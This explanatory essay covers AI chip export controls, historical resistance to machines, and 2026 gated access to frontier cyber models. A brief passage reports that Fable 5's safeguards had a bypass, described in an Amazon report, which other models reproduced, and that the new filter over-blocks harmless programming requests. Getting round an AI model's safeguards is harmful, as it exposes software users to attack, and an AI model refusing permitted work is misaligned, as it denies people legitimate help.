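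Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as missing or diverted, equivalent to nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. It discounts doubtful allegations and assumes that the authorities and journalists notice about a quarter of the trade, a figure based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. This gives about 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal, by the number that each seems to sell, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of the computing power in China, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

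The range is wide because nobody knows how many smugglers go unnoticed. Customs records support the view that the trade is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a larger gap for Taiwan, with China recording 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. That gap is harder to interpret, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it went first, and many servers contain no restricted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He argued in his written statement that no company could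 stop it alone.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, tried to count all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

| How Chinese companies get it | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacture | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rental of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

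Rented chips are the largest source of computing power and the least certain. ChinaTalk doubted that companies could use distant chips for large training runs, because signals take time to travel. That seems too pessimistic, since the training happens inside the data centre and engineers only need to send it instructions and data. If companies can train this way, American law left open the most useful route to computing power until November 2026.

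Chinese companies also stockpiled before each tightening of the controls. The investment fund behind the AI company DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the first controls, and DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on H800s, which were legal to buy only until October 2023. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Orders were less useful if the chips had not arrived before the rules changed. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, but most were due in 2024, after the October rule.

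The latest rule has had an immediate effect in South-East Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four countries there, that banks froze loans for some data centres, and that owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

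### How much the controls have held China back

According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. Some of that gap would exist without export controls, because American companies have spent far more on AI. Before the controls took hold, Nvidia typically earned 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in China. If China had obtained a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers have sold worldwide, it would have 4 million. ChinaTalk's estimates imply about 1.8 million inside the country, or 2.8 million including rented chips. By this crude measure, the controls may have deprived China of between a third and a half of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies would have fallen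 behind the American spending boom even without the controls.

China is furthest behind in manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. Without foreign supplies, its output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028, because Nvidia is growing faster. Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, cites another research group's estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

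An effect on the models themselves is harder to show. DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, but the best Chinese open-weight models are still only months behind American ones. A chip shortage limits how many people can use a model and how many experiments its developers can run, so a country may fall far behind in how much AI it uses before its best model falls far behind.

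Restricting chip exports to China has hurt US trade. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 on H20 chips it could no longer sell. China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, and the US commerce secretary later described renewed chip sales as part of a deal to restore them. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports.

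American industry has divided over export controls much as British industry did. Nvidia makes the chips and wants to sell them, and Huang has argued that giving up the Chinese market harms the United States. Some companies that use the chips, including Anthropic, have supported the controls on national security grounds, and the controls also serve their commercial interest. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up. Huang's case is strongest if open sales would have kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. But Beijing turned away most H20s and H200s when Washington was willing to allow their sale, so much of that market was probably already lost by 2025. The earlier controls may be one reason Beijing was so determined to do without American chips.

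### Heads, materials and factories

The three technologies spread in different ways. Thousands of workers had the knowledge of spinning and could take it abroad, and other countries had the wood, iron and running water to use it. To keep the secret, Britain would have had to spend decades stopping every trained worker from leaving. Later, more of the knowledge was in machine tools and blueprints, but Britain was slow to shift its attention from people to equipment.

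Knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb leaked just as easily. Fissile material was harder to get, because making it takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, which is very expensive and difficult to hide. This difficulty could not stop a superpower, but it slowed smaller states. It also gave inspectors something to measure, whereas a treaty against knowing how to build a bomb would have been unenforceable.

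Only a few factories can make advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the best AI processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Huawei employs excellent designers, but they cannot reproduce a factory from what they know, and a stolen lithography machine would be of little use without ASML's parts and engineers. The United States therefore needs the Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean governments to cooperate, whereas Britain could pass its bans alone.

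A finished chip is much harder to control than the factory that made it. Chips are small, Nvidia sells millions of them, and someone in Shanghai can remotely use one that sits in Malaysia. American export controls have therefore done more to stop China from making advanced chips than from using them. They do even less to contain the methods for training a model, which engineers can memorize and take to a new employer, as Samuel Slater did when he brought British cotton-spinning technology to America.

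## How have rulers, guilds and professions kept machines out at home?

Rulers, guilds and professions have used laws, membership rules and contracts to keep machines from people at home, whereas a government that keeps a technology from foreigners usually wants its own people to have it. The best-known case is printing in the Ottoman Empire. Gutenberg was printing in Germany by about 1450, yet Istanbul had no lasting official press for books in Arabic script until the 1720s.

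### Guns and printing presses

The Ottomans knew about printing early. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened another in the 1560s, each using their own alphabet. Printing lagged only in Arabic script, the script of Turkish, the language of government. The Ottomans adopted cannon and firearms quickly, so they were not hostile to foreign inventions in general.

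*The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) explains the difference by each technology's effect on the sultan's revenue. People pay taxes more readily if they think the ruler has a right to them, and religious scholars encouraged that belief through sermons and legal opinions. One sixteenth-century chief jurist ruled that the tithe, nominally a tenth of the crop, could lawfully be as much as half. The scholars' authority rested on teaching students face to face. Cheap books would have let people learn without them, which would have made their support less useful to the sultan. Firearms, by contrast, strengthened the army, which helped to collect taxes by force.

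In their model, the sultan's revenue is

β₀S₀ × θe^(gθ).

Here S₀ is output without the technology, β₀ sets the share of output the sultan can collect, and θ measures how freely people may use the technology, starting at 1 for no use. g is positive if the technology raises the sultan's legitimacy and negative if it lowers it.

Suppose free printing would raise output by half, so θ can rise to 1.5. If g is −0.5, free printing cuts the sultan's share of output by 22 per cent, but output grows enough to leave him with 17 per cent more revenue, so he allows it. If g is −0.8, he does best by allowing only enough printing to raise output by a quarter. If g is −1.2, free printing would cut his share by 45 per cent, and he does best to ban printing altogether. Nobody knows the real value of g, so the model shows only that a ban could have left the sultan with more revenue.

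Ease of enforcement may explain why Jews and Armenians could print. Coşgel and colleagues point out that an official can recognise a forbidden typeface at a glance but has to read every book to check for forbidden ideas. They argue that European rulers had less to fear from printing because they already depended less on the Church, and that the sultans relented once they could also draw support from provincial notables.

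### The missing decrees

*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) found very little evidence for the claim, repeated in many histories, that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in the 1480s and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. The earliest known source is André Thevet, a French priest who published the story in 1584. He gave no evidence and knew no Arabic, according to Blair (2023), in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. Of the four decrees on printing from before the nineteenth century that historians had cited, Schwartz found only two to be real, and neither was a ban. A 1588 decree ordered officials to stop people from seizing two European merchants' printed Arabic books, and a 1727 decree allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul.

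Printing may have been restricted even though the decrees are missing. Coşgel and colleagues also doubt the decrees, but they cite an Ottoman scholar who observed that the archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so a genuine one from the 1480s would be missing too. There are also reports of a narrower restriction, on Arabic type. Sabev's *The Müteferrika Press* (2025) cites a French traveller of the 1540s who wrote that Jewish printers in Istanbul could not use it. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planned to print an Arabic text there in Hebrew letters "because the Turks do not want" Arabic type. This is better evidence than Thevet's because the collector had no obvious reason to make Ottomans look backward.

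*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) concludes from such material that printing was banned in practice, whatever the law said. Any such ban was incomplete by 1700. A Christian press in Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic type from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or they may be forgeries.

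### Who would have bought the books?

A printer has to pay for presses, type and paper before selling any books. Nemeth (2022), in *Overlooked*, doubts that printing could have been profitable in Istanbul before the nineteenth century. In the 1590s the Medici press in Rome published Arabic works by Muslim scholars, partly for sale in the East. Sabev cites an eighteenth-century inventory that listed 3,906 unsold copies of three of these works. Readers used to fine handwriting disliked the way European type joined the letters, and the books often contained mistakes. When the government finally approved a printed Koran in 1874, the printers used lithography, which reproduces handwriting.

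Coşgel and colleagues reply that few Europeans could read either, yet Bibles still sold. They are probably right that printing would have benefited the empire as a whole. But a printer needs enough buyers to cover the cost of an edition when it is printed, and later gains in literacy would have come too late to supply them.

Another explanation for the delay in Ottoman printing is that it protected scribes. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who lived in Istanbul in the late seventeenth century, denied that the law forbade printing and wrote that the Turks did not want to ruin the city's 90,000 copyists. The figure is hard to believe, since it would probably have been more than a tenth of the population. Nemeth also objects that a supply of scribes cannot by itself explain the delay, because the Ottomans had plenty of archers and adopted firearms anyway.

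Ottoman religious scholars helped to run the first press. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, notes that three judges checked Müteferrika's books for errors, and that senior religious scholars revived the press after his death in 1747. However, the 1727 decree excluded Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and commentary on the Koran. The scholars could therefore supervise printing while texts in their own subjects were still copied by hand, which looks more like taking control of the press than refusing it.

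Presses did not multiply after 1727, as they should have if a ban had been the main obstacle. Müteferrika printed fewer than twenty works, and Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real start of printing in the region to the nineteenth century. This suggests that weak demand accounts for a good part of the delay, although religious books, which were still excluded, would probably have sold best. The case for some official restriction on Arabic type remains strong, and protecting religious authority is a plausible motive. The death penalty for printing is probably a legend, and so is the idea that two decrees held the press back for almost three centuries.

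### When guilds blocked machines

Guilds left much better records. A guild was an association of craftsmen or merchants with a legal monopoly of its trade, usually in one town. Its members had spent years learning skills that a machine could make worthless. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who feared that a shoemaker who used new tools to make 70 shoes a day, when others made 20, would ruin a hundred or more other shoemakers. Guilds lobbied against new devices, forbade members to adopt them and boycotted goods from places that used them. Guilds that fixed minimum prices to stop members from undercutting each other also unintentionally removed the reward for finding a cheaper method.

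But guild masters also invented and adopted many techniques, and the historian S. R. Epstein argued that apprenticeship and travelling journeymen helped to spread them. According to research by Epstein and Maarten Prak, summarised in *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (Desmet and Parente, 2013), guilds were most likely to resist a machine when it saved labour, when they had political power and when trade was bad.

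Ogilvie judges that guilds harmed innovation overall, because the same trades usually did better where guilds were weak. The Dutch city of Leiden limited or banned guilds in its textile trades and introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797. In Normandy, 85 per cent of cotton manufacturing had moved into small guild-free enclaves by 1782. English spinning machines reached the German lands first in the Rhineland and Saxony. In the Rhineland, an owner who faced opposition from one guild could get a permit from the state next door, while Saxony's rulers had spent two centuries weakening the guilds.

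Some of these places might have prospered for other reasons, such as cheap labour or water power. The Normandy figures also show that a guild could keep a machine out of its own town, but the machine's owner could often set up a few miles away. Blocking machines therefore harmed the guild towns more than it harmed the country.

Desmet and Parente argue that a guild's power to block a machine depends on the size of the market. Suppose a machine costs £1,000 to install and saves £1 on every piece of cloth, and the weavers can impose another £800 of costs through lawsuits, strikes and sabotage. An owner who sells 500 pieces would lose money on the machine anyway, so the weavers need no guild to stop it. At 1,500 pieces the machine would earn £500, which is less than the £800 the weavers can impose, so they form a guild and block it. At 3,000 pieces it would earn £2,000, and the owner can defeat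 the weavers or pay them off. Guilds should therefore be most common in middle-sized markets.

Desmet and Parente find this pattern among Italian guilds from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century. Evidence from Oudenaarde in Flanders is similar. In 1541, master tailors and bakers there, who served the town, employed one or two apprentices each, while masters in tapestry, the main export trade, employed about 30 workers. However, a count of guilds does not show what they blocked, and many guilds ended because governments abolished them. Desmet and Parente answer that growing industries had gained enough influence to get the abolition laws passed. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any end to a guild would then support it.

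Guilds' choice of members often undermined their claim that their rules guaranteed quality. The ribbon-makers' guild of Rouen admitted over half its masters as masters' sons who had served no apprenticeship, and a third through special privileges. Fewer than a tenth had completed the training the guild called essential.

### William Lee and the queen

The most popular story about a ruler refusing a machine concerns William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman who invented a stocking-knitting frame in about 1589. Elizabeth I is supposed to have refused him a patent because the frame would turn her poor subjects into beggars. Modern writers on technology, including Acemoglu and Robinson in *Why Nations Fail*, treat this as a clear case of a monarch blocking progress for fear of unrest.

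The queen's speech comes from much later accounts. In the best-known early version, which Gravenor Henson published in 1831, she also objects that the right to make stockings for the whole country is too important to give to one man. That would be an argument against a monopoly. Refusing a patent also did not stop Lee or anyone else from using the frame. Lee took his machines to France and died there, but his brother brought most of them back to London. By 1657, machine knitting was large enough for its masters to obtain a charter for their own company. Even if the story is true, the refusal did not keep the frame out of England for long.

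### The army and the Luddites

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers tended to side with workers against the machines that would replace them, because they usually had more to fear from workers who lost their trade than to gain from the machines. Frey holds that Britain industrialised first partly because its government stopped siding with the workers. Merchants and manufacturers had gained influence in Parliament, and falling behind rival countries had become dangerous.

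By the late 1700s, the British authorities had begun to protect machines from the workers who broke them. In 1769 Parliament made it a capital crime to destroy a mill. When crowds in Lancashire wrecked cotton machines in 1779, the army put them down, and local magistrates declared that driving the machines out of the county would only send them to another. Cloth finishers in the wool trade then asked Parliament to enforce a 1551 statute banning the gig mill, a machine for raising the surface of cloth. Parliament instead suspended the old rules and repealed them in 1809.

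The Luddite attacks began two years later. In Nottinghamshire the attackers were framework knitters, who earned their living on descendants of Lee's machine. They objected mainly to employers who cut their pay and used wide frames to produce cheap, badly made stockings. In Yorkshire, cloth finishers attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that replaced their work. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

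These events fit Frey's argument well, but workers under the same government could still keep machines out in some places. In the west of England they resisted scribbling machines, which prepare wool for spinning, and gig mills for much of the eighteenth century. Desmet and Parente report that this resistance was a major reason the region lost its lead in woollen cloth to Yorkshire. In 1830 farm workers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, and many farmers did without them for years afterwards, although courts transported hundreds of the rioters to Australia.

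It is also unclear whether the government's support caused industrial growth or resulted from it. Desmet and Parente would expect Parliament to favour the owners once larger markets had made them rich. Others attribute Britain's early start to high wages and cheap coal, which made machines more profitable there than elsewhere. Britain probably needed both this incentive to use machines and the government support that, in Frey's account, allowed owners to keep them.

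### Dockworkers

American dockworkers have had more success than the Luddites. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, the union for Atlantic and Gulf coast ports, went on strike for three days over pay and automation. Its members ratified a new contract in February 2025, which raises wages by about 62 per cent over six years and runs until 30 September 2030. The contract rules out fully automated equipment, which works without human control. Employers may install semi-automated cranes if they provide jobs to go with them.

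The contract affects ships, as well as importers and shoppers who had no part in negotiating it, but the economic cost of keeping automation out may be modest. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had cut operating costs by 15 to 35 per cent, but that their productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 per cent. If those figures are right, port employers have given up savings on labour more than faster ports. The cost of keeping automation out will grow if better AI makes the machines faster before 2030.

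The union argues that automated equipment exposes ports to hackers and foreign spies, since most large port cranes come from China. The concern is serious, but cranes with operators are also connected to networks, so security standards would address it more directly than staffing rules. The union's stronger argument is about jobs, and politicians have accepted it. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the dockworkers and said the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers. From Frey's account, we would expect this when workers have votes and a union that can close the ports.

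### Licensed professions

A licensing law can restrict the use of AI in a profession without mentioning it. Nearly everywhere in the United States, only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice tailored to a person's case. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI tell a defendant in traffic court what to say, after state bar officials warned its founder of possible prosecution. Lawyers may use AI to research cases and draft documents, so the rule reserves the technology for the profession and withholds it from people who want to do without a lawyer.

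Clients do need some protection. The Federal Trade Commission found that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" worked as well as a human one, and fined it $193,000 in an order made final in February 2025. Licensed lawyers have also filed AI-written documents that cite imaginary cases. A licence does not prevent such mistakes, though it gives the courts somebody to punish. But some people get no advice at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans received too little help or none for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems.

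An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. Defenders of these laws point to chatbots that have encouraged delusions or failed to respond properly to people considering suicide.

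The evidence for a complete ban is weaker. In a Dartmouth College trial of 210 adults, published in March 2025, people with depression who used a specially designed chatbot reported that their symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent. The comparison group was only on a waiting list. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, so the trial does not show that unsupervised chatbots are safe. But it does suggest that regulators could approve particular systems after testing, as they do with drugs. The Illinois law also does little about people who confide in general chatbots that are not sold as therapy, and those chatbots may be riskier.

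Some of the barriers in medicine are starting to loosen. American states generally require a licensed clinician to prescribe drugs, but a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a system from Doctronic can renew prescriptions for many common drugs without a doctor approving each one, though doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. California, by contrast, has since January 2025 required insurers to leave any decision that a treatment is medically unnecessary to a licensed professional. That law protects doctors' authority, but patients also have good reason to want it.

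There is little direct evidence yet of how such rules affect the use of AI. A 2015 White House review of licensing in general found that stricter rules usually raised prices and seldom had a measurable effect on quality. Unlike an unlicensed human, one faulty AI system can make the same mistake with thousands of patients, so these findings may understate the value of checking AI before it is used.

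### Driverless vehicles

Drivers have no national licence comparable to a doctor's, and they depend more on politicians. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. American opponents more often talk about safety. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy self-driving truck. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, supported the bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. New York requires a person at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

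These rules have slowed driverless vehicles in some places without stopping them. Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, while California still barred them from its roads. Texas has gained an early lead in driverless trucking, much as Yorkshire gained from resistance to machines in the west of England. Such rules protect a city's taxi drivers better than its truck drivers, because a robotaxi operating in Texas cannot serve a passenger in Manhattan.

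The safety argument was strong in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. The evidence for its rival Waymo is much better. A 2025 study, mostly by Waymo's own researchers, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company's role calls for some caution, but the difference is large and is a good reason to license companies on their safety records. It also makes a rule that every vehicle must have a driver look increasingly like job protection.

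## Who decides who may use the strongest AI models?

Professional licences restrict the use of AI in one line of work at a time. In 2026, AI companies and the US government began to restrict access to the strongest models. In the spring, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their best cybersecurity tools. By July, the White House was reportedly approving the users, and by October, Anthropic had published rules that let even individuals apply for access.

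### Anthropic picks its partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The company did not plan to release the model to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws in that software.

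The case for keeping the model from everyone else rested on the software flaws it had already found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic told the programs' maintainers about both flaws, and they fixed them before it described them publicly.

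If everyone had received the model on the same day, criminals could have searched for such flaws alongside the maintainers. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a maintainer has to find it, write a repair and persuade users to install it. A head start helps maintainers find and repair flaws, but it helps much less with getting the repairs installed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) for a Windows flaw that was already public. An organisation that takes weeks to install repairs would be in danger however carefully Anthropic released the model.

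Large software companies were sensible partners for this purpose. A rural hospital does not write its own operating system, so it probably gains more if Microsoft has the model than if the hospital does. But two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with security start-ups that had no access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

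OpenAI soon adopted a similar system. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its public GPT-5.5 model with fewer safeguards, for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Its Daybreak initiative offered the ordinary model for general use and more permissive versions to approved users. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls the initiative more open than Anthropic's but still carefully controlled. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports tests suggesting that even the ordinary GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, so Anthropic's technical lead over public models lasted only a few weeks, though OpenAI's safeguards limited what the public could do with the model.

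On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but its safeguards block most non-routine cybersecurity work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners.

### Two orders in ten days

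President Trump signed an executive order on vetting the strongest AI models on 2 June, after shelving a nearly identical draft in May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive it, and work with the government to select those partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry had wanted 14.

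The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. But the 30-day limit applies only to the government's head start, and trusted partners may have a model for any length of time before the public does. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of flaws, but doesn't oblige the National Security Agency to report every flaw it finds using a developer's model. The agency has spied on foreign computers through flaws it kept secret, so it has a reason to want early access that is unrelated to protecting the public.

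Ten days later, the government used export control law to force Anthropic to restrict access. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

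The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company that they had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The method came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones that remained on sale, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results.

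Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the head of a cybersecurity company also disputed the government's grounds and described the research as defensive (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

Critics disagreed about the government's motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports that some saw the order as a new punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had invited the order by publicly describing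 its product as a munition. That would explain why officials took the Amazon report seriously, but not why they did not restrict equally capable models.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the time that Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

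Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to important models, quick reports of misuse, and staff and compute for joint research. It had already been doing some of this for nearly two years. Still, after the standoff the government had firmer promises of cooperation than its voluntary order had required.

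### Customers approved one by one

OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June it released Sol to about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limited release, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". TechSpot noted that it was unclear how customers could qualify. The government approved a general release after less than two weeks, and OpenAI began it on 9 July.

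OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction, because the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market.

The government then seems to have taken a larger part in choosing partners. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating who could use new models from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, connects this to a government programme called Gold Eagle and notes that the lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed official approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

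Officials finished the detailed framework for reviewing models on 1 August. They showed it to selected technology companies but did not publish it. In early September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights had largely been left out of the discussions. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported.

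This kind of secrecy helps large companies, even if nobody intends it to. A developer that knows the threshold and timetable can plan its launch around them, while one that doesn't may promise a finished model to customers and then learn that it has to wait. A start-up with six months of money left would spend a sixth of it during a 30-day wait, which would barely affect Google.

Only a few rich companies can now train models strong enough for the rules to cover, but that will soon change if the threshold is fixed, because the best open-weight models are only months behind. The government has a fair reason to keep the test secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. But it could publish how long a review may last, who can become a trusted partner and how a company can challenge a decision, since none of this would reveal anything about the test.

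### Who can use Mythos 5.2

Anthropic began to widen access again in late August, when it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, which checks customers' software. On 6 October it opened a larger verification programme with published rules. The latest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to the product directory TrustList (*Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In December it was available to approved security workers and life scientists.

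The rules for security workers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, depend on the work:

- Independent researchers and other individuals can apply for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, if they have a paid account and prove their identity. Organisations can apply too. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission, to test their defences, have to supply evidence of their competence and security. They can have up to 75 users. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but has been taking longer.
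- Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers can have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target date.

Anthropic also made Mythos 5.2 available to verified American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud on 30 November.

People outside these groups can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and they lose little in most fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 75.3 per cent for Mythos and 74.6 per cent for Fable on a test of scientific research by AI agents. The restriction matters mainly to people who have a legitimate use for the blocked abilities but cannot pass the vetting.

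The time that the public waited depends on whether a version with safeguards counts.

| Model | Restricted from | What the public then received | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Fable 5, a newer model of the same class with safeguards, on 9 June | 63 days |
| Fable 5, after the export order | 12 June | The same model with an extra filter, on 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | The same model, on 9 July | 13 days |
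| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Fable 5.2, with safeguards, on the same day | None |

No Mythos model without those safeguards had reached the general public by 5 December, almost eight months after the launch of Glasswing.

Even a 63-day wait for everyone else can benefit those who already have access, because AI capabilities quickly become cheaper to match. A company that could use Mythos Preview without restrictions during that time would have had it for much of the period when it was hardest to match. Anthropic reduced this advantage by giving its partners the model for defensive security work, so a bank could use it to repair its software but was not supposed to use it to design better products.

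### Leicht's case that access will narrow

In May 2026, before either of the June orders, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that unrestricted access to frontier models would become the exception. In *Cut Off*, he argues that security concerns, scarce compute and the American state's interests will each narrow access, and that they reinforce each other.

For security reasons, Leicht expects developers to give each dangerous new model first to defenders, then to vetted customers, and to everyone only when it is no longer the best. Developers also worry about distillation, training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. If competitors can copy a model this way in six months, its developer has only that long to earn back the cost of research. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and tighter limits on bulk use, even where nobody fears a cyberattack.

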